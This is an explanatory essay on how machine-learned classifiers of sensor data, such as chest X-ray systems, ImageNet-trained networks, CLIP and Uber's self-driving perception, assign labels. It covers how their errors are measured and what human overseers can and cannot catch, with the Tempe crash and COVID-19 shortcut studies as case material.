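# Explaining and overseeing machine-learned classifiers of sensor data

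## From sensor reading to label to human overseer

A perceptual classifier is a learned program that assigns a category, or label, to sensor data such as an image or a sound. Hospitals use these programs to look for tumours and collapsed lungs on scans, carmakers to recognise pedestrians, and security firms to detect guns and faces on camera feeds. In most of these settings, a human overseer is supposed to check the output, or at least be able to overrule it. Researchers have built many tools that try to explain a classifier's output to the overseer, and the practical test of such a tool is whether it helps the overseer catch wrong labels. Applying that test requires knowing roughly how a classifier produces a label and how often the label is wrong.

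### One chest X-ray, from detector to report

An X-ray machine records how much radiation reaches each point of a detector behind the patient, producing a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system called Inspectra CXR processes these images. A Bangkok company that employs half the paper's authors built the system for Thai hospitals. The software resizes each image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a little over a million numbers, and evens out the contrast.

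The numbers then go through a neural network, which is a stack of many layers of simple arithmetic. A unit in the first layer multiplies the brightness values in a small patch of the image by a set of numbers (its weights), adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is large enough. It might respond to an edge between dark and light. Units in the next layer do the same with the outputs of the first, so they respond to combinations of edges. Many layers later, some units may respond to something like a blurred lower corner of the lung. Patterns like these are called features, and the network learns them rather than having a programmer write them in. The standard network at the core of the Thai system has 121 layers, and the company added modules that compare one region of the image with others, much as a radiologist compares the left lung with the right.

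The last layer outputs a score for each of nine findings, including tuberculosis, an enlarged heart and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The system reports a finding when its score is above a threshold. The developers chose a separate threshold for each finding, using images they had kept out of training. The system also draws a heat map, an overlay marking the parts of the image to which the method attributes the output.

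*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes the last steps, from label to human overseer, at a hospital in Singapore that used a different product. The software sorted waiting X-rays into four levels of urgency. When a radiologist opened one, the software showed each suspected finding as a tag with a probability and a heat map. The radiologist accepted or rejected the tags, added anything else worth noting, and finalised the report. Across 1,054 X-rays, eight radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases and added a finding that the software had not flagged in 3.1%. The median time per report was 32 seconds, down from 2 minutes when the same radiologists had read the same images unaided some weeks earlier.

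Sridharan and colleagues take the removals as a sign of active oversight, which is reasonable. But the study did not check the reports against an independent reference, such as a CT scan, so nobody knows how many of the removed findings were real or how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The lopsided figures would fit software that flags findings readily. They would also fit radiologists who look mainly at what the software flags, a form of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence.

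### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights. The procedure takes a batch of labeled images, computes the network's scores, and uses a formula to measure the error, meaning how far the scores are from the labels. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. The procedure adjusts all the weights in those directions and moves on to the next batch. Chamveha and colleagues started with weights from a network trained on everyday photographs, then went through their training images ten times in batches of ten, adjusting the weights hundreds of thousands of times. Their collection had 874,858 X-rays from one Bangkok hospital. A program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and radiologists then corrected them. Only 472 of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so the error formula counted mistakes on rare findings more heavily.

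Nothing in this procedure obliges the network to use the sign a doctor would use. Any pattern that lowers the error will do.

The same chain applies to other sensors. A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, and software commonly converts the measurements into a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment, which a network can process like a photograph. Radar software computes a grid of distances and speeds from the delay and frequency shift of echoes. A radio receiver can record how a Wi-Fi signal changes as people move through a room. But how well the person at the end of the chain can judge the data without the software depends on the sensor. A radiologist can form an opinion by looking at the X-ray, but hardly anyone can look at a grid of radar echoes and see a pedestrian.

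General-purpose models that accept images and text can also classify sensor data. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) describes a method that prompts such a model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a retinal image shows signs of a given disease, and obtains a score to which a user can apply a threshold.

### Measuring the errors

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Changing the threshold raises one and lowers the other, sometimes by a lot. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, tried different thresholds on the same network for detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) at a Munich hospital. In a sample of 200 outpatient X-rays, a radiologist had found fluid on 47.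 At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.145, the system flagged 22 of these and raised 3 false alarms. At 0.009, it flagged 41 of them and raised 47 false alarms. Over a full year of outpatient X-rays, this change increased the share flagged from 10.6% to 44.0%.

The threshold should therefore depend on how harmful each kind of error is, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. In their example, a model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Recommending extensive surgery when that chance is 10% or above means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. They object to the common practice of maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

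AUROC, the figure that developers most often advertise, uses no threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random real case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it depends only on the ranking, dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the threshold. The Thai system had a milder form of this problem when Chamveha and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 13 hospitals across the country. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.994 to 0.970, but mean sensitivity at the fixed thresholds fell from 92% to 82%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, sensitivity fell from 91% to 67%, though the 67% is rough because there were only 118 cases. The developers correctly point out that the network still ranked patients well and that the scores had moved relative to the thresholds, but a hospital that kept the thresholds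 would still have missed the cases.

An overseer looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the category is among everything the sensor examines.

Take 1,000 people of whom 6 are ill, and a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 90% of the 6, which is about 5 people. It also flags 5% of the 994 who are well, which is about 50. So there are about 55 flags and about one in ten is right. In general,

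precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

The example is not far-fetched. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. For chest X-rays, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% with some abnormality. The same classifier performs very differently across that range:

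| Ill per 1,000 people | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

If 6 in 1,000 people are ill rather than 10, the number of true flags falls in proportion, but the number of false flags barely changes because nearly as many people are well. At 6 in 1,000, specificity would have to reach about 99.5% for even half the flags to be right.

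Results from real systems match the arithmetic. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial product on 10,456 chest X-rays, 1.2% of which showed tuberculosis. For tuberculosis, AUROC was 0.964, sensitivity 95.2% and specificity 87.2%, but only 8.3% of the flags were correct. The share can be even lower in *QureRadEmbed* (2026), which sets a separate threshold for each chest X-ray finding by the sum-maximising rule that Van Calster and colleagues reject. Its AUROC for empyema (pus around the lung) is 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, but the other reported figures imply that only about 2% of the empyema flags are correct.

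Some researchers think AUROC is misleading for rare conditions and would replace it with measures based on precision. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that AUROC measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases, and that the mistake is to read it as a measure of usefulness. It seems right to keep using AUROC but to be wary of inferring from it that a model is useful.

Low precision can also be acceptable. Sultan and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer, defend their thresholds by arguing that a brief check of a false alarm does far less harm than a missed emergency. In the worked example, a flag raises the chance of illness from 0.6% to about 10%, and on average fewer than one of the 945 people without a flag is ill. But someone has to check each flag, including the false ones. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (Yoshida,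 Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs with the physicians who read X-rays first in a Japanese screening programme. The programs marked more of the suspected cancers (62.5% to 77.3%, against 59.3%). On normal X-rays, they made between 65 and 147 false marks per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the physicians. Part of the gap may be because the physicians could often consult a patient's earlier X-rays and the programs could not.

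### Four jobs for a person

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. Under that definition, it matters a great deal which part of the chain from sensor reading to label the overseer can see.

The Singapore radiologist is a reader, someone who judges the raw data as well as the output. A reader can catch both false flags and misses because they can see the image. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use "gate" to mean a person whose contribution every decision needs. They add that a gate can be a formality, because somebody who clicks "approve" on everything is part of the process without overseeing it.

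A reviewer of alarms sees only what the system has flagged. For example, a guard who receives a video clip whenever software reports a gun can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch guns the software missed. The alarm threshold therefore limits how many guns the guard and the software can find together. When guns are rare, most of the guard's work is dismissing false alarms.

The driver of a partly automated car is a standby operator who must take over when the car fails or reaches the limit of what it can handle. Baum and Laux use "switch" for a person who can redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. But automatic emergency braking is over before a driver could correct it, so a person can control it only by adjusting the settings beforehand. Gaube and colleagues also note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring.

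An auditor examines the whole system by reviewing logs and error rates over weeks or months. The auditor usually acts too late to help the individual patient but can have a threshold changed, order retraining or take the system out of use. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and safety officers watch for a decline in performance. Detecting a fall in sensitivity like the one at the 13 Thai hospitals is a job for an auditor, because a reader sees the misses one at a time and may take each for bad luck.

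These names are not standard. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025), for instance, refers to operators, maintainers, reviewers, coordinators and auditors. One person can also hold two of these jobs, as when a radiologist corrects a report and then alerts the safety officer to a pattern of similar errors. Baum and Laux worry that people who help run a process lose the distance they need to oversee it, and recommend an independent overseer at another level.

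### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

In *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Ward distinguishes local from global explanations. A local explanation identifies the parts of the input that mattered to one decision, such as a heat map on a single X-ray. A global explanation covers the whole model, and one way to get it is to build a simpler model that behaves approximately like the original. Some models are simple enough to need neither, but a 121-layer network is not, so people must rely on explanations constructed after training. These can differ in faithfulness, which is how well they describe what drove the output, as opposed to how plausible they look.

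Chest drains show why the distinction between local and global explanations matters. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain into the chest, so the two often appear together in training images, and Rudolph and colleagues mention a known tendency of classifiers to mistake the drain for the condition. A reader who sees that the heat map highlights the drain has reason to doubt that particular flag. An auditor needs to know whether the model responds to drains in general. One heat map cannot establish that, so the auditor needs a global explanation or a test on many patients with drains and no pneumothorax. Either kind of explanation is of little use to a driver who has two seconds to take the wheel. It has to come earlier, in training, or later, when investigators work out what went wrong.

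## How the categories are chosen and assigned

The Thai chest X-ray system reports nine findings, which its developers chose. If a patient has a condition that isn't on the list, the system can only flag one of the nine or flag nothing. Before a classifier labels anything, people also write instructions for the annotators who label the training images, decide what to do when annotators disagree, and set the threshold for reporting a finding. An overseer usually doesn't see these decisions, but any of them can make a label wrong, even when the network has learned exactly what its training data contained.

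### ImageNet's list of labels

Researchers developed much of modern image classification on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories, first released in 2009. As Crawford and Paglen recount in *Excavating AI*, its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words developed at Princeton University in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms and nests the groups, so that "chair" falls under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". The ImageNet team kept only nouns, on the theory that pictures can show the things nouns name. It then gathered images from the internet and paid online workers to sort them into the categories. The workers sorted an average of 50 images a minute.

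This works reasonably well for apples but badly for people, who account for 2,833 of the categories. Because WordNet covers the words people use, including insults, ImageNet acquired categories such as "loser", "wimp" and "kleptomaniac", along with racist slurs. Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a woman asleep on a plane under "snob". An annotator can check the label "apple" against a photograph, but nothing in a photograph could make "snob" correct. To expose the problem, Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on the person categories alone and let the public upload photographs of themselves. In 2019 the ImageNet team announced that it would remove half of the 1.5 million images in those categories (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

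These labels probably did not reach many products. "ImageNet" usually means a smaller set of 1,000 categories that its creators chose for an annual competition, and most classifiers in use derive from that set. Crawford and Paglen write that it left people out, though WIRED (2019) counted three categories for them: scuba diver, groom and baseball player. The episode is therefore better evidence of how carelessly people can compile a label list than of what deployed classifiers do.

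Crawford and Paglen argue more broadly that every list of categories has politics built into it. Their argument is most persuasive for inner states such as emotions. One emotion-recognition dataset consists of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions, with labels such as "anger" and "happiness". The women were acting, so a classifier trained on the dataset learns to recognise acted anger, even if it is sold as recognising real anger. The argument is less persuasive for a collapsed lung, because a CT scan can establish whether the label is right.

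### What the annotators were asked to do

Even for ordinary objects, many ImageNet labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the 50,000 images that researchers use to score classifiers on the 1,000 categories. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any category. A third of the images show objects from several categories, but the original scheme allowed only one label per image. That label was typically the search term that had retrieved the image, which may not name the most prominent object.

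The new labels also depended heavily on the instructions. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and annotators could recognise them only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team then changed the instructions to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing. It also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team reported several labels on 33.3% of images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in earlier relabeling efforts.

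The error rate depends on which labels are used to measure it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports a rate of 11.1% using the labels from Volkov and colleagues and 15.7% using an older set. For 86% of the images, the two sets agree on whether the original label was right.

Guo also shows how label errors can mislead an auditor. He ran 66 classifiers on the 50,000 images and collected the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of these, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything present. An auditor who collects a system's most persistent errors should therefore have people recheck the labels before drawing conclusions about the system.

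A classifier can also learn labelling errors from its training data. Correcting the labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by 5.1 percentage points, but raised that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, by only 0.05. The accuracy figures that Volkov and colleagues publish imply that EVA-02 gave the original label on at least a third of the images where the new annotators replaced it with another category. The most likely explanation is that the network learned the dataset's recurring mistakes. But the new annotators were not wildlife experts, so the network and the original label may have been right on some pictures of similar species.

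### Written reports and panels of radiologists

The cheaper of the two common sources of labels for X-rays is a program that extracts findings from radiologists' written reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives an example of how this fails. A doctor had sent a lymphoma patient with a fever for an X-ray to check for pneumonia, and the radiologist wrote "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". The program recorded pneumonia as present. Such programs also have trouble with hedged phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion".

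The expensive alternative is to have several radiologists label the images. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from images with labels from reports for the same 650 patients in Cambridge. Two consultant radiologists labeled each X-ray without seeing the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants also labeled the reports without seeing the images. The report labels were negative for 59% of the findings marked present on the images, and the image labels were negative for 40% of the findings marked present in the reports. Better software for reading reports would not remove this gap, because people read the reports in this study. An older comparison on 1,000 X-rays, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), also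 found large disagreements in both directions.

Much of the disagreement between labels taken from radiology reports and labels assigned from the images alone arises because the writer of a report knows things that the image does not show. A hazy patch on an X-ray could be infection, fluid or blood, and radiologists use the patient's history to decide which. Another cause is that reports omit some findings. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) notes that developers typically treat an omitted finding as absent, though the radiologist may have seen it and thought it not worth mentioning.

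The panel's labels may be wrong, because radiologists often disagree about images. Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people labeling the same report reached a kappa of 0.80 to 0.94 on four common findings, while two people labeling the same X-ray reached 0.67 for fluid around the lung and only 0.15 for atelectasis.

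The developer then has to choose a rule for handling disagreements. With two annotators, a finding could count as present if either marked it, or only if both did. For atelectasis, the either-one rule closely matched the senior radiologist's decisions (kappa about 0.90), while the both-must-agree rule hardly matched them (0.21). The senior radiologist must usually have sided with whoever had marked the finding. A developer who chose the stricter rule because it seemed more careful would have trained a classifier to miss much of the atelectasis that the senior radiologist accepted.

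A network trained on labels from radiology reports will probably make different errors from one trained on a panel's labels. Radiologists don't always write down mild or long-standing abnormalities, so a network trained on their reports learns to leave these unflagged. Where the radiologist wrote "pneumonia" partly because of a fever, the network has to match that judgement without knowing about the fever. This encourages it to use shortcuts, meaning cues that go with a category in the training data but are not what makes something belong to it. A panel's labels are based on visible signs, so a network trained on them will tend to flag faint patches that a doctor who knew the patient would dismiss.

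Report labels can still train a useful classifier. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on report labels from an American hospital and tested them in Hanoi against the consensus of five radiologists. For one network, mean AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 at the original hospital to 0.893 in Hanoi, although thresholds set at the first hospital worked poorly at new ones. The researchers suggest that the Hanoi labels were cleaner, which fits with random labeling errors partly canceling out across 100,000 images, though consistent errors do not. But the patients also differed, and AUROC fell slightly at Stanford, where panels had also set the labels.

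The source of the labels also affects which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of models for atelectasis using each set of labels, and the two rankings were only weakly correlated (about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order). A hospital comparing such models could buy a different one depending on who labeled the test images.

### Categories that the user types in

Changing the categories of the classifiers described so far requires collecting new labeled images and retraining. CLIP, which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), removed that requirement. A user types a phrase for each category, and the software finds the phrase that best fits the image. *CHiLS* (2023) uses the common term "open vocabulary" for such models because they accept any set of descriptions.

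CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training on images with captions adjusts both networks until an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption. To classify a new image, the software computes the cosine similarity *s* between the image and each phrase, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A formula called a softmax then converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The share of phrase *k* is

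p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ),

where the sum runs over every phrase on the list. The phrase with the largest share becomes the label. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and the smaller it is, the more a slight lead in similarity counts.

Suppose the image shows a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing, and τ is 0.01. With invented but plausible similarities, rewording one of three phrases changes the winner:

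| Phrase | Similarity | Share, original list | Share, reworded list |
|---|---|---|---|
| a car | 0.21 | 1% | under 1% |
| a bicycle | 0.25 | 72% | 5% |
| a pedestrian on a crossing | 0.24 | 27% | not on the list |
| a person pushing a bicycle | 0.28 | not on the list | 95% |

The image, the networks and the similarity to "a bicycle" are the same in both columns. The shares measure only how each phrase compares with the others on the list, so some phrase always gets the highest share, even if none fits. An overseer who sees "bicycle, 72%" should not take it as a 72% chance that the object is a bicycle.

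OpenAI's own experiments with CLIP showed that adding one phrase can change the results substantially. In one experiment, CLIP classified 10,000 photographs of faces using a list that contained race and gender labels, four animal labels, and the labels "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". It gave a crime or animal label to 35.0% of the photographs of children aged 3 to 9. Adding the word "child" to the list cut this to 4.3%. Another experiment used images from surveillance cameras. The original captions made the test easy, and CLIP chose the right one 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.1% when a near miss was added, such as "parking lot with red car" for an image with a white car.

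The wording of the labels also matters, because "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such sentences added another 3.5.

The threshold for assigning a label is a separate choice. On photographs of members of Congress, a threshold of 4% gave labels such as "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both sexes. At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

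Newer models still depend on the list, and not all are more accurate at this task. CLIP's accuracy on the original ImageNet labels was 76.2%. After leaving out the images that fit no category, Volkov and colleagues measured 86.7% for a large version of SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to CLIP, and 72.5% for GPT-5.4. SigLIP 2 learned by scoring each image-phrase pair separately, without a softmax, but a user who asks for the best match from a list can still change the answer by editing the list.

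This flexibility complicates oversight. A measured error rate applies only to the list of phrases that was tested, so a hospital or police force cannot rely on it after somebody edits the list. An auditor needs a record of the exact phrases and threshold behind every output. Retraining created an occasion for review, whereas anyone can change a phrase in seconds, or keep trying phrases until the software returns the label they want. The flexibility also helps readers of the output, who can add a plausible alternative to the list and see whether the software still returns the same label.

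### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software did.

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour with a safety driver behind the wheel. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflections of laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. It based the prediction on the object's past positions and on a goal that depended on the object's label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to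 continue along the lane.

When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its past positions. With only one position left, it could not calculate a speed or direction, so it often treated the object as stationary. Herzberg was walking across the road towards the car's lane, and the software recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
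| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software gave the woman a new label, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new track, it still assigned her the wrong goal, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

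The software's categories included "pedestrian", but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. The NTSB blames a design that did not consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. That explains the missing goal better than the failure to label her a pedestrian, since a person on foot should look much the same wherever she crosses.

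At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second to verify the hazard and give the driver time to take over, but it did not alert the driver. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

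The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 simulations and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The safety driver was there to intervene in emergencies. Footage from inside the car showed the driver looking down towards the centre console, where the driver had put a phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the three minutes before the collision, the driver looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted 5 seconds. The driver began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Fortune (2019) reported that the driver had been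 watching a video, and that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months earlier.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about complacency, the loss of attention that tends to occur when automation usually works. Both judgements seem fair. The driver should have been watching the road, but Uber had made one person's attention the main safeguard against a known weakness in its software. The relabeling was a sign of trouble more than 5 seconds before impact, but the system did not alert the driver to it.

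Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Keeping the positions may matter more than getting the label right, because a car can avoid something moving into its path without identifying it.

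## Why learned perception is hard to see into

Investigators of the Tempe crash could explain why Uber's software expected Elaine Herzberg to stand still, because engineers had written the rule that discarded her past positions. It is harder to explain why the software labeled her a vehicle at one moment and "other" at the next. In most self-driving cars, a neural network chooses the label, and its code contains no explicit definition of a vehicle.

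### Secrecy, training and mismatch

The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out in 2016 that people call a system opaque for three reasons. The maker may keep it secret. The people who deal with it may lack the training to read it. Or its workings may be so unlike human reasoning that even an expert with full access cannot follow them.

Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS combines more than 130 factors, but its documentation suggests that people could follow the calculation if the company published it. Lack of training is another fixable cause of opacity, since a radiologist who cannot read code can ask someone who can.

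The mismatch between a network and human reasoning remains even after a company has published everything and a hospital has hired an expert. Scorzato (2024) argues that this lack of understanding limits how far anyone can interpret a network, whatever their skill. Duede (2022) notes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that anyone with the file can inspect every weight, and that the whole network amounts to one very long formula. But people lack an explanation, in terms of lungs or pedestrians, of what the parts of the formula contribute.

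### How a network stores patterns

A network is hard to interpret partly because it usually spreads a recognisable pattern, such as a blurred lower corner of the lung, over many units, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described a unit in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Some units do come close to responding to only one pattern.

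Sharing units allows a network to store more patterns than it has units. In this invented example, four units store six patterns, and each pattern activates two of the units:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest drain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pacemaker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| arrow drawn on the image | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| hazy patch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rib fracture | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
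| metal clip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A unit in the next layer can detect the drain by adding the outputs of units 1 and 2, subtracting those of units 3 and 4, and passing on the result if it is positive. A drain alone gives 2, and every other pattern alone gives 0 or less. Five similar units can detect the other five patterns. The scheme fails only for certain combinations. A drain and a metal clip together activate all four units, so the sum is 0 and the detector misses the drain. A pacemaker and a rib fracture together would produce the same activity. If such combinations are rare in the training images, the mistake adds little to the error that training reduces.

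Examining unit 1 explains very little, because it responds to drains, pacemakers and arrows. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, the patterns overlap to varying degrees, and nobody has the table to start with. Methods such as sparse autoencoders can recover something like it, with mixed success.

The steps in the calculation also don't correspond to rules that a person could state and dispute. Rudin describes a program that did learn such rules, three of them, for predicting re-arrest. One predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and a judge can object to it. A standard 121-layer network, by contrast, has about seven million weights, and changing any one of them usually makes almost no difference to the score, so no single weight is the reason the network flags something.

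### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In 2020 many research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained these results. Developers had typically taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, even in the style of lettering, would distinguish positive X-rays from negative ones.

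DeGrave and colleagues trained 121-layer networks in the same way on two collections of X-rays. One combined 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital with 408 from an online repository of COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The other combined 96,270 X-rays from a hospital in Valencia with 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. They report an AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the collection used for training, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other collection. Guessing would score 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

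The positive and negative X-rays in the Valencia data still differed, although the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts there because both sets came from one region. The beam had passed through the patient from front to back, a view that radiographers often use for sicker patients, in 58% of the positive X-rays and 5% of the negative ones.

To find out what the networks were using, the team began with heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that someone had added, and the corners of the image. The team then trained other networks to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. The redrawing added or removed haze in the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but it often also changed the letters and the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the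 opposite class. This shows that they relied on something that had changed, but it doesn't show which change mattered.

Editing the X-rays by hand confirmed that particular cues affected the network's output. In one test, the researchers swapped the side-marking letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. These letters lie outside the lungs and should not affect the result, but the network's estimate of the probability that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. At most four of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size had as large an effect. The estimate for the positive image fell only from over 99.9% to about 98.7%. In another test, the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, and the estimate rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1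 in 100. These results come from single examples, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations for the drop in performance. To see whether large networks are especially prone to shortcuts, they tried a smaller network and a simple statistical model built on a network's features, but neither did better. The gap also remained when they counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted visible signs in the lungs, which suggests that it did not come from Valencia patients who had tested positive without such signs.

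The study tested reconstructions, so its findings are evidence about a way of collecting data more than about any one published classifier. DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tended to publish directions for training a network but not the trained network. Because training involves chance, the same directions can produce many different networks, and the team audited hundreds. Janizek reports that the results depended heavily on the data and little on the network's design. The team's main advice is that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases.

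Other researchers try to steer the network towards the right part of the image. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes one such method, GazeGNN, which combines each X-ray with a record of where a radiologist looked. This should make the network less likely to rely on a letter in the corner, but it can't guarantee that the network uses the lungs as the radiologist did.

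### Texture and shape

Networks can also learn surprising cues from data that was not combined from two sources. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a standard network trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time. Texture is a good cue in ordinary photographs, where elephant skin nearly always belongs to an elephant. When the researchers repainted the training images in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the category, the same kind of network trained on those images chose the shape 81% of the time.

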